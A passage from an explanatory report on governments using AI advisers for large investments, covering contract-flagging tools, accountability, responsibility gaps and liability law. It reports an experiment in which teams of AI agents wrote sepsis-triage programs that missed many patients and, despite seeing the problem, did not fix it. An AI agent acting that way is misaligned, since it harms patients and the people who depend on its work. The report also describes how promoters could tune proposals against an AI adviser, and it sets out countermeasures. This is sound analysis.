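Lavingia gave VA staff a list with the contracts flagged as "munchable" at the top, and said nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA said its experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling them. It had cancelled nearly 600 by the time of ProPublica's report, far fewer than the tool had flagged, so a flag did not automatically lead to cancellation.

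ProPublica identified at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research. The tool didn't necessarily cause these cancellations, because the VA had started cutting contracts before Lavingia arrived. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it did. According to ProPublica, Democrats on a Senate committee later counted 655 cancellations and found that the VA's lists left out dozens and contained significant errors.

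People in a hurry had made similar mistakes without this tool. *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) reports that the VA planned to cut 875 contracts, then dropped some of the cuts after journalists found that many of the contracts provided critical services. It settled on cutting 585, worth about $1.8bn. In that period, some employees had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each defense to 255 characters.

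A person who could find no information about a contract would probably have asked for the rest of it. Software can request it too, but only if its designer allows "not enough information" as an answer.

A current model could read every contract in full, which would remove one cause of error, but it might still miss something important. Artificial Analysis found that the best model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, met all of the experts' criteria on 33.2% of tasks in a test that requires models to combine evidence from long professional documents. A model also could not learn from documents which services the VA considers essential if nobody there had written that down.

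### Proposals written for the machine

Once promoters learn what an AI adviser rewards, they can write their proposals to fit. After Lavingia published the code, several VA contractors wrote to him to find out why they had lost contracts or how to keep them. Their questions don't show that they gamed the system, and Lavingia argued that transparency was good. But anyone who read the code could see that the model checked the first few pages for patient care, so a contractor could make sure that the next contract mentioned it there.

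There is no documented case of a promoter rewriting an investment proposal to suit an AI adviser. The danger is an inference from promoters' long record of understating costs to win over officials, and from experiments in which fake analyst ratings swayed language models. A promoter with a copy of the ministry's model can also test a hundred drafts on it and submit the one it rates highest, which isn't possible with a Treasury official.

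Suppose that wording alone typically moves the adviser's estimate of a project's net value by £50m in either direction (one standard deviation, with a bell-shaped distribution). The best of 100 drafts will then score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average draft:

Expected gain from rewriting = 2.5 × £50m = £125m

A project with a true net value of minus £100m would appear to be worth £25m and would rank above an honestly written proposal worth £20m. The ministry could reduce this £125m gain by converting every proposal into the same plain format before the adviser sees it. If that cut the effect of wording to £10m, the best of 100 drafts would gain only £25m.

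Plain formatting doesn't help if the promoter changes the passenger forecast instead of the prose. To catch that, the ministry needs some checks that promoters can't prepare for. Companies that test AI models have a similar problem, because developers may tune their models to published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its factual questions private for this reason. When it launched the current version of the question set in October 2026, the net scores of 86 models differed by only 0.2 points on average between public and private questions, which suggested little tuning.

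A ministry could likewise publish its criteria without saying which figures it will verify. It might send someone to count passengers at three randomly chosen stations. If unannounced checks repeatedly make one promoter's figures look worse, officials should distrust the rest of that promoter's proposals.

### One model, many governments

Suppose 20 governments each plan a £1bn railway, and each uses an AI adviser whose benefit forecasts are typically wrong by 30%. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the typical error in the total benefits of all 20 railways is

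30% × √((1 + 19*r*) ÷ 20)

If the errors are independent and partly cancel, the typical error averaged across the 20 governments is about 7%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 22%. If all 20 use the same model and it makes the same mistake everywhere, it is the full 30%.

Each government faces the same risk in all three cases, but shared errors are harder to notice. An official who doubts a forecast might compare it with other countries' forecasts. If they all come from one model, their agreement looks like confirmation but adds no independent evidence. Buying from a different company helps less than it seems to, because rival companies' models make many of the same errors.

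A mistake can also do more harm when many governments make it together. If they all relied on a model that overrated one kind of power plant, they would order it at the same time from the same few suppliers. Prices would rise, and each government would pay more for a plant that was already a poor choice.

These are inferences, since no group of governments is known to have made the same bad investment because of a shared model. In the closest case, Deloitte gave reports containing invented research to an Australian and a Canadian government in the same year. There is no evidence that its teams in the two countries used the same tool.

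The Deloitte case also shows that governments could share errors long before AI, by hiring the same consultancies. Governments also copy one another's methods, so a flaw in British guidance could affect appraisals in many countries. But two copies of a model are much less likely to disagree about the same railway than two consultants from one firm. One advantage of a shared model is that when one government reports an error, the developer can correct it for all of them, though too late for railways already under construction.

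### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

When several AI agents share an appraisal, each can complete its own task and the result can still be wrong. Suppose one agent calculates that the station programme will take eight years to build, another values the benefits as if they begin next year, and a third adds up the figures. If the department pays the £1,000m at the start and the benefits arrive eight years late, the net value is about minus £23m, not the £287m in the summary.

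*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

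The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money, because no program could catch 95% of sepsis cases on a budget of $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The budget was enough to treat only 14.

In the standard team, one manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the experiment, programs written by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs written by single agents. They missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

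The pattern changed in a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to balance audience size against misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A ministry therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

Srinivasan and colleagues used another language model to classify the agents' behaviour. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover the harm, and to try to fix it once they had discovered it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in that task, but for less of it in the news task. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their assignments even when they saw a problem they would have fixed if working alone.

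The most reliable remedy was for the manager agent to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and for one agent to take responsibility for meeting them, with the power to change any part of the program. In the station appraisal, such an agent would check that the construction schedule and the benefits used the same opening date. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, nor did a group chat.

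A third set of tasks was more like the work of government advisers. Teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from managing hospital costs to getting around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's, but appointing an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. The difference between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the other models.

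All the agents ran on Anthropic models, and the first two tasks forced them to sacrifice one goal for another. The experiments show that teams can neglect the whole, but not how often they would do so in a real appraisal.

People fail in the same way. Srinivasan and colleagues drew on research into bystanders who don't help in an emergency and into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The unchecked model in the West Coast rail competition is another case of people failing this way. But a junior analyst can at least mention a worry to a colleague, whereas the coding agents in the standard team had no way to message one another.

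### What changes when the project is large

Large investments make all of these failures more expensive, although the evidence for them comes mostly from smaller or different decisions.

| Failure | Where there is evidence of it | What a large investment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Fire services, using models older than today's AI | The asset may serve the wrong purpose for 60 years |
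| Invented facts | Reports to governments on welfare and health staffing | Contractors may start work before anyone checks the source |
| Speed without context | A review of public contracts | A ministry can sign a new contract, but it can't restore a valley that it has flooded |
| Gamed proposals | Inferred for AI; documented with human officials | A promoter needs to succeed only once to win £1bn |
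| Errors shared by governments | Inferred | Many countries may commit money before the first results arrive |
| Neglect in teams of agents | Laboratory experiments | The mismatch may not show until builders put the parts together |

The identical values in Lavingia's list were a visible warning, but a ministry that builds one dam has no list of values to compare. The errors in Deloitte's Australian report came to light within weeks because a reader who knew Crawford's work had never heard of the book the report cited. A reader can't rely on such knowledge to recognise a false passenger forecast for 2050.

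By the time the passengers fail to appear, the government has spent the money. In the earlier example of stations that cost £1,000m but bring benefits worth only £552m, finishing them loses £448m overall. A department that discovers the error during construction can also stop and write off what it has spent. Ignoring the timing of payments,

Loss = the smaller of £448m and the amount already spent

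If the department discovers an error after spending £200m, it loses that money. Once it has spent £448m, less than half the budget, discovering the error no longer saves any money on this project.

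## Who is responsible when an investment made on AI advice fails?

Suppose a minister approves the £1,000m station programme because an AI adviser forecasts benefits of £70m a year, but the finished stations bring only £30m a year. Society has lost £448m. People who ask who is responsible may then be asking any of four questions.

| Question | What the answer depends on | Possible answer for the stations |
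|---|---|---|
| Who must explain the decision? | Who holds the post that carries the duty | The accounting officer and the minister |
| Who deserves blame? | What each person knew and could have done | The manager who cancelled the adviser's back-test |
| Who is legally liable? | Contracts, statutes and proof of a breach | The vendor, perhaps up to the value of its fee |
| Who pays? | Who is left with the loss | Taxpayers and passengers |

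A minister may have to explain a failure that was nobody's fault, and a vendor may deserve blame but owe nothing under its contract.

### Explaining the decision

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If consequences are impossible, the actor is only supplying information.

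An AI adviser can't be held accountable for its advice. It can answer a committee's questions, but it has no post or income to lose. If the ministry switches it off, only its users and its vendor lose anything. A person or an organisation therefore has to be responsible for the advice.

Publishing the advice isn't enough for accountability either. Bovens regards openness as a precondition, because a forum needs information, but publication doesn't oblige anyone to examine that information. A ministry could put the adviser's whole appraisal of the stations online without any member of parliament reading it.

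Officials usually answer to several bodies with different concerns. Members of parliament may ask why the minister chose the stations, auditors may ask whether anyone checked the forecast, and judges may consider whether the decision was lawful. Engineers also answer to their profession, and one who signs a careless cost estimate may have to defend it before a disciplinary tribunal. A language model belongs to no profession, so if it produces the same estimate, nobody has to defend it before such a tribunal unless an engineer adopts it as their own.

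### Many hands

A forum also has to identify the right actor, which is harder when many people contributed to the decision. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), calls this the problem of many hands. The investment in the stations could involve the company that trained the model, the vendor that adapted it, the official who wrote its instructions, the consultants who supplied the passenger data, the analysts who reviewed the result, the accounting officer and the minister. Each can truthfully say that the others contributed.

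Bovens describes four ways to assign responsibility. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, which is simple, but taxpayers who have already borne the loss would also pay for any fine on a transport department. It can hold the person at the top to account, as parliaments do with ministers. It can treat every member of a group as answerable, which suits a small board better than a department of thousands. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is the fairest method but needs the most investigation.

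Thompson (2014) favours judging individuals, warning in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers little, and that the gesture often ends the search for the people who made the mistakes. Investigators can find these people more easily by describing the failure more narrowly. No one person caused the £448m loss, but one manager may have decided not to compare the adviser's forecast with a reference class of similar projects. That manager can't plead ignorance just because this particular error was a surprise. Thompson argues that competent officials should expect common kinds of failure and take precautions, and overoptimistic forecasts are among the most common.

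The American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals. One of its chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have split the commission. Thompson thinks the omission weakened its recommendations, because readers learned that agencies had failed to share information but not which officials should have shared it. An inquiry into the stations would have the same weakness if it concluded only that "the AI forecast was wrong".

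Even a thorough inquiry may find faults that are small beside the loss. An analyst could have checked the forecast against a reference class in an afternoon, and skipping that check is too minor a fault to justify blame in proportion to a £448m loss.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think AI will produce many harms for which nobody had enough knowledge or control to be fairly blamed. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this argument its classic form:

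1. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. The maker of a learning machine can't predict its behaviour, because the machine keeps changing as it learns from its surroundings.
3. The operator often can't supervise the machine, because it has information that the operator lacks or works too fast.
4. Some of the harm that such machines do is therefore nobody's responsibility.
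5. Society can't do without these machines, so it has to live with the gap or find new ways to assign responsibility.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built the system correctly and could not have foreseen this, and nobody in the building had set the lift to avoid that floor.

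The argument needs some changes to apply to an AI adviser. A language model usually doesn't learn while a ministry uses it, because the vendor fixes its parameters beforehand. But its makers still can't predict what it will conclude about a particular railway, so a version of the second step still holds.

The third step is weaker. Matthias considers having a human expert check the machine's output and take responsibility for it, but he rejects this for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer because the machine is meant for places without experts. A finance ministry can employ experts, and if it has too few, that is because someone decided not to hire them. The fifth step is weaker still, because governments built railways for well over a century without AI advice.

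Matthias also holds that statistical knowledge of a machine doesn't make anyone responsible for its individual errors. Knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. Requiring a guarantee seems too strict for public investment, where no forecast comes with one. An official who knows that railways go over budget by 40% on average can't say which railway will, but we would still blame the official for budgeting as if none would.

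### Replies to the argument

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides philosophers into fatalists, who think nobody can close the responsibility gap, deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it, and a group in between that proposes new forms of responsibility. One deflationist reply is that officials who choose to rely on a system remain responsible for the results. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) cites scholars who regard even the most complex algorithm as a human tool.

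Lawyers have a similar idea. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, explain that courts ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. An AI system's unpredictability is then part of the foreseeable risk and no excuse. (Blycha and colleagues have an interest in the matter, since they promote their own system for tying AI agents to legally responsible people.)

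This reply is harder to defend when the adviser is much better than the official. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) models a control-room operator who receives alarms from an automated system. The system detects faults so much better than the operator that a sensible operator would always obey it. The operator then contributes nothing to the outcome, although the law might still hold them fully responsible. A minister who does best by approving every recommendation is in the same position.

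But someone chose the adviser, decided how to test it, and kept or dismissed the staff who could have disagreed with it. These people had plenty of knowledge and control when they made those choices. If they tested the adviser well and the stations failed anyway, perhaps because a pandemic emptied the trains, there may be nobody to blame. That can happen with human forecasts too. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of their own, and society bears the cost.

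Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI leads to too many responsible people rather than too few. He thinks people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. A careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck isn't to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him, and he owes them an account of what happened. In the same way, the developer, the analysts and the minister might all owe the public an explanation for the stations. This doesn't settle which of them deserves blame, and when several people owe an explanation, each may wait for someone else to give it.

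Institutions can prevent that by assigning responsibility in advance. Thompson proposes naming overseers who must watch how an organisation works and correct its weaknesses. If they neglect this duty, the public knows whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the failure. The Macpherson Review applies the same principle in its rule that every important government model needs a single senior owner.

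How much naming an owner achieves depends on the kind of responsibility gap. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists four, taken from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In gaps of moral and public accountability, nobody can explain the decision. In a gap of active responsibility, nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. A named owner with staff and authority can prevent harm and explain decisions, but naming someone doesn't make them culpable for an error they had no way of finding.

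*The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports that no solution to the moral gap is generally accepted. Even without one, a government can decide today who must test an AI adviser and who must explain its use.

### Blame without control

Assigning responsibility in advance can also go wrong if the person who gets it has little power. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technical system and its makers at the expense of the nearest human operator.

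Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that clogged. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the blame stopped with them.

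People blame the person closest to a failure partly because that person's mistake is easy to see. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) notes that this person is also often the easiest to sue. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim.

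In the station programme, the blame might fall on a junior analyst who had 20 hours to review the adviser's appraisal, no access to its passenger model and no authority to delay the decision. An inquiry that blamed only the analyst, whose name is on the review form, would miss the managers who set the 20 hours and signed a contract without access to the model. Investigators can avoid this by asking what each person could have found out and what they could have stopped. The analyst would deserve some blame for ignoring the ticket-gate counts, but not if they never received them.

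### The official who must answer in Britain

British law and practice start at the other end of the hierarchy. The accounting officer of each public body answers personally to Parliament for its spending. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* sets four standards for that spending:

- Regularity: it has legal authority and the approvals it needs.
- Propriety: it meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's controls.
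- Value for money: it is good value for the public purse as a whole, compared with the alternatives and with doing nothing.
- Feasibility: the body can carry it out accurately and on time with the resources available.

Saying that the AI adviser recommended the investment satisfies none of these. An accounting officer may use the adviser's forecast as evidence, but has to judge how good that evidence is. HM Treasury's *DAO 03/25 Guidance on Government investment and strategic support* (2025) requires accounting officers to judge even the benefits that nobody can quantify, so an AI system's ratio of 1.29 for the stations would not be enough.

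If a minister wants to proceed with a project that fails one of the standards, the accounting officer must ask for a written direction. According to *Ministerial Directions*, the government's collection of these documents, it has normally published them since 2011 unless the matter must stay confidential. Suppose the adviser puts the stations' net value at minus £13m, the accounting officer agrees that they are poor value, and the minister still wants them. The direction then shows Parliament that the minister chose to proceed against the accounting officer's judgement.

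The same procedure can work when the adviser recommends the investment. An accounting officer who thinks nobody has tested the forecast properly can refuse to accept it as proof of value for money, and the minister must then order more checks, drop the project or sign a direction. But this works only if the accounting officer is willing to object, and one who routinely accepts the adviser's figures will not ask for a direction.

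For the biggest projects, the accounting officer must put the assessment in writing when approving the outline business case, and again if costs, benefits or risks later depart from the approved plan. HM Treasury requires departments to publish a summary of each assessment, and a business case within four months of the Treasury's approval. The reasons for approving the stations will still be on record in 2050, when their passengers can first be counted, though the accounting officer who gave the approval will probably have retired by then.

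Accounting officers' own judgement of AI advice is becoming more important. HM Treasury's *DAO 01/26 Reforms to spending control and accountability framework* (2026) shifts more of the responsibility for good spending from the Treasury's controls to departments and their accounting officers. This makes it clearer who must answer for a failed investment, but a department may have to find a flaw in its AI adviser without the Treasury's help.

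### Australia's duty and the courts

Australia's Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013 similarly requires the person or board in charge of each agency to promote the proper use of public resources, where "proper" means efficient, effective, economical and ethical. Section 71 forbids a minister to approve spending unless, after reasonable inquiries, the minister is satisfied that it would be a proper use of the money. Larger investments should require more inquiry. Reading an AI adviser's one-page summary might be enough to approve a purchase of office chairs, but it would hardly be enough to approve a dam.

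Courts can also intervene if an official hands over a decision that the law assigns to them. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the English housing minister refused a company permission to dig for gravel because he had a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court overturned the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. The housing minister could consider his colleague's opinion but could not treat it as final.

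A policy of funding whatever an AI adviser ranks first could fail for the same reason. A habit of following the adviser would be harder to challenge, because a minister who has approved forty recommendations in a row can say that each one was convincing. Courts are also generally reluctant to second-guess how ministers spend money.

Courts have already ruled against public bodies that relied on tools they hadn't checked. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the prison service had broken its legal duty to use accurate information. It had used psychological risk scores for Indigenous prisoners for years without finding out whether the tests worked for them. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal found that a police force had failed to satisfy itself that its facial recognition software was not biased by race or sex. The manufacturer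 had kept the details secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the police from their duty to check. Courts would probably also reject this excuse from a ministry whose vendor won't reveal how its AI adviser works.

In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel most of the interest on his debt. Most of the judges held that the letter wasn't a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. If ministers let AI recommendations take effect automatically, a contractor might find that the government had never legally approved its project.

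Duties to give reasons also limit how far officials can rely on a system they can't explain. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them. Dutch authorities used software called AERIUS to calculate nitrogen pollution for permits. In 2017, the Dutch Council of State ruled that the government had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind these calculations without waiting to be asked, so that people who wanted to challenge a permit could check them. If a new dam would flood a farmer's land, the farmer needs to see the assumptions behind an AI adviser's forecast for the same reason.

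None of these courts ruled on AI advice about a large investment, and several applied statutes written for other purposes. But in *Ewert* and *Bridges*, the public body remained responsible for checking a tool that someone else built.

### Is SKAI legally a director?

SKAI, the AI system with a vote on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, raises the question of whether a machine may formally take part in a decision at all. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, sets out the dispute. (The author is Yersain Ospanov, a lawyer at the firm Unicase, and not the fund's managing director of the same surname.)

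The case against SKAI starts with Article 54 of the law on joint stock companies, which allows only a natural person (a human being) to be a director and forbids directors to delegate their functions. Samruk-Kazyna has its own law, but that law applies the ordinary company rules to the fund except where it provides otherwise, and it has no separate rule on who may be a director. People also have to upload SKAI's documents and might have to sign its ballots, which a court could regard as delegation.

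The fund defended the appointment in a letter to an association of minority shareholders. It cited Article 8 of its own law, under which the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder, the government. On this reading, the fund's law overrides the general one, and the government may elect anyone, including a machine.

The case against SKAI is stronger. A rule about who elects directors doesn't determine who is eligible, just as a rule that voters elect a president doesn't abolish the minimum age. Ospanov adds that the fund's reading might let the government elect a company as a director, which Kazakhstan's ordinary company law doesn't allow.

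Even if SKAI's appointment is unlawful, few people could use that to overturn one of the board's investments. Under Article 58, a director can challenge a decision that broke the law's procedures, but only if that director was absent or voted against it, and the human directors have agreed with SKAI on practically everything. A shareholder can challenge an unlawful decision that harms the shareholder's or the company's interests, but the fund's only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI. Article 58 does not give citizens or business partners the right to challenge a decision.

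If a case did reach court, the investment decision might stand even if the court struck out SKAI's vote. A proposal needs five votes when all eight board members take part, so an approved proposal would still have at least four of the seven human votes, which is a majority. However, the court could also hold that an ineligible director invalidates the procedure whatever the count.

Votes by absentee ballot are more vulnerable, because they are valid only if enough ballots arrive in time. Suppose the quorum is half the board and four of the eight members return ballots, including SKAI. Without SKAI, only three of seven members have voted, and the decision fails. The board held most of its 2025 meetings by absentee ballot. Ospanov points out that it is unclear who would sign SKAI's ballot or whether it would count towards the quorum.

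The uncertainty could hurt the fund even if nobody sues. Ospanov advises investors to consider asking for written promises of compensation, including for lost profit, in case a court cancels a decision because of SKAI. The fund would then bear a risk it had created by giving SKAI a vote. International Holding Company, based in Abu Dhabi, avoided the problem by making its AI system, Aiden Insight, a board observer that can comment but not vote.

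SKAI also has no legal personality, so a court can't hold it liable. If all eight members approved a disastrous pipeline, only the other seven could face a claim. Kazakhstan's law on AI came into force in January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), but it doesn't make it much easier to pursue the people who built or supplied the system. Khamidullina, writing for the legal publisher Chambers, criticises the law for not defining an AI system's developer, distributor or integrator, which makes it hard to divide liability between them.

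### Can the government get its money back?

Investors have recovered money from companies that made bad forecasts. Brisbane's Clem7 toll tunnel opened in 2010 and attracted far less traffic than the engineering company AECOM had predicted. The tunnel's owner collapsed within a year. Investors who had relied on the forecast when they bought shares brought a class action, and AECOM settled it for A$121m. The receivers of the company behind Airport Link, another Brisbane toll road, sued the engineering firm Arup for more than A$2bn over its traffic forecasts.

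A ministry that relied on a bad AI forecast would have a harder case than the Clem7 investors, who had read the forecast in a document that offered them shares. The law gives special protection to people who rely on such documents. A ministry usually has only its contract and the ordinary law of negligence. It would have to prove that the vendor was careless, and a forecast can be wrong without carelessness. The Clem7 case also settled without a judgment on whether AECOM's forecast was negligent, so it gives later claimants little guidance.

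In court against the vendor, the ministry would also have to show that it relied on the forecast. This could embarrass its officials, who would stress to Parliament that they had used their own judgement. Both claims can be true if the officials checked the forecast carefully before accepting it. If they barely looked at it, the vendor can argue that the loss was partly their fault.

A refund of the adviser's fee is easier to get than damages, but much smaller. After Deloitte delivered a report that cited invented sources, the Australian government sought a refund of only the final instalment of the A$440,000 fee. If a government had invested £1bn on a consultant's bad advice, even a full refund of such a fee would be a tiny fraction of that sum.

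AI vendors also limit their liability. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes how providers disclaim harm that occurs when others use their systems, and how having a "human in the loop" shifts liability to users. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at the previous year's fees. If a ministry pays £2m a year for its adviser and loses £448m on the stations, such a cap would let it recover less than 0.5% of its loss.

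Courts have so far been clearer about the liability of organisations that use AI than about the liability of vendors. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A government that gave citizens or investors false information from an AI adviser could have the same defence rejected. They also cite *Mobley v Workday* (2024), in which an American court let a claim proceed that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent. The ruling could help some people sue vendors directly, but it concerned hiring and did not decide whether the vendor was liable.

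The European Union's new Product Liability Directive won't help a ministry much either. It covers software, including AI, and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. But the directive compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, and it excludes purely financial losses. A passenger injured by an AI-controlled lift in one of the new stations could claim under the directive, but the ministry couldn't use it to recover its £448m.

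A ministry could try to negotiate a higher cap, but it would have to pay for it. If the vendor estimated a 5% chance of having to cover a £448m loss, its expected cost for that one recommendation would be about £22m, eleven times the annual fee in the example. Full liability could also give the vendor a reason to make its system too cautious, because it would pay for every bad project the system recommended but nothing for the good ones it rejected.

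## Which decisions may a government hand over, and on what conditions?

Suppose a transport ministry has 60 proposed rail projects but money for only 20. It asks a language model to rank them, and the minister approves the top 20. Most people would let the model estimate the projects' costs but not set the national infrastructure budget. Ranking falls between these two tasks, and many rules on government AI don't clearly cover it.

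### Do current rules cover the ranking?

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. *Annex III* lists the uses that count as high-risk, and two of them come close to covering the ranking. One is evaluating "the eligibility of natural persons" for essential public benefits and services, but the ministry is evaluating railways. The other is serving as a "safety component" in running roads, utilities such as water and electricity, or critical digital infrastructure. The second use doesn't include railways, and deciding which railways to build isn't the same as operating them. The ranking is therefore almost certainly not high-risk.

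A ministry that used AI to rank bridges or power lines would probably escape the high-risk rules too. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of how the Commission interprets the list of high-risk uses. It counts a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk, because people could be hurt if the system missed one, but not a system that forecasts energy demand to optimise the electricity grid. It also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, even though a malfunction could affect the grid's stability, because the link to any harm is indirect. By that reasoning, an AI adviser that wrongly put a weak bridge last in line for replacement wouldn't be high-risk either, even though people might drive over the bridge for another ten years.

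The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment made in July 2026, made the exclusion more explicit. Systems that serve only purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The rules for the high-risk uses on the list don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The ministry must still support AI literacy among the staff who use the model, but this duty doesn't require it to test whether the model can rank railways.

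American rules for federal agencies, set by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), go further. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines AI as "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on certain interests. These include individual interests, such as civil rights and access to housing, as well as critical infrastructure and strategic assets. A federal agency's use of AI to rank rail projects could therefore qualify, but not automatically, because the uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact include designing and building safety-critical infrastructure but not choosing which infrastructure to fund.

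If the ranking is high-impact, the agency must test the model before using it, even if it can only query the vendor's system and study the answers. It must also assess the expected benefits compared with its existing process. A reviewer who took no part in developing the system then examines the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver.

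Other American rules apply when an agency buys the model. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that agencies must initially determine whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers contracts for language models, whatever decisions the models inform. The contracts must address compliance with principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, though a model that meets both can still overestimate passenger numbers. Agencies must also give staff a way to report violations.

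Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that help to make "an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed other changes to this clause but kept those words. The ministry's ranking concerns railways rather than clients, so the directive probably doesn't cover it. It might be covered if cities applied for rail grants and the model scored their applications, because each city could count as a client. This would hold even if a person approved the scores, since the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems used in administrative decisions, and the scope test includes those that only assist an official's judgement.

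Britain's transparency standard is broader but requires less. The UK government's scope policy requires central departments to publish a record of any tool with "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect". The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* suggests considering economic effects on organisations and groups as well as individuals. A tool that ranks rail projects should qualify, since its ranking affects every town that gains or loses a line. But a ministry could publish an accurate record of a bad adviser and keep using it. The ministry also can't record a tool it doesn't know about, and it may not know if an analyst quietly asks a public chatbot to rank the projects.

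British departments had published a record for every tool they had identified as in scope by March 2025, and the OECD then counted 125 records. Such a duty is still rare, as Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* that fewer than one in five of the 135 countries they examined require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems.

The company-law rule that threatens SKAI's seat on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund wouldn't affect a ministry that uses a language model to rank railways. But the country's new AI law leaves it unclear which of the model's suppliers would be responsible for a bad ranking.

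Canada's rules leave a gap because they focus on individuals. The EU's rules leave one because they share that focus and define safety narrowly. The American and British rules can cover an AI adviser's ranking of projects, but whether the American ones do depends on how an agency interprets "principal basis", and the British ones require only disclosure. Legislators could close the gap with a spending threshold, for example by requiring tests for any AI adviser whose output might change a decision to spend more than £100m. Governments already use cost thresholds to decide which projects need extra scrutiny.

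### Is a human approver enough?

The usual safeguard is to require a person to approve what the AI recommends, but OMB's definition doesn't treat this approval as an exemption. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a later memo from OPM, the US government's personnel office, explains why. It tells agencies to consider what actually justifies the decision. The AI output generally isn't a principal basis for the decision if an official examines the underlying record and reaches an independent conclusion, but it is if officials merely ratify the output.

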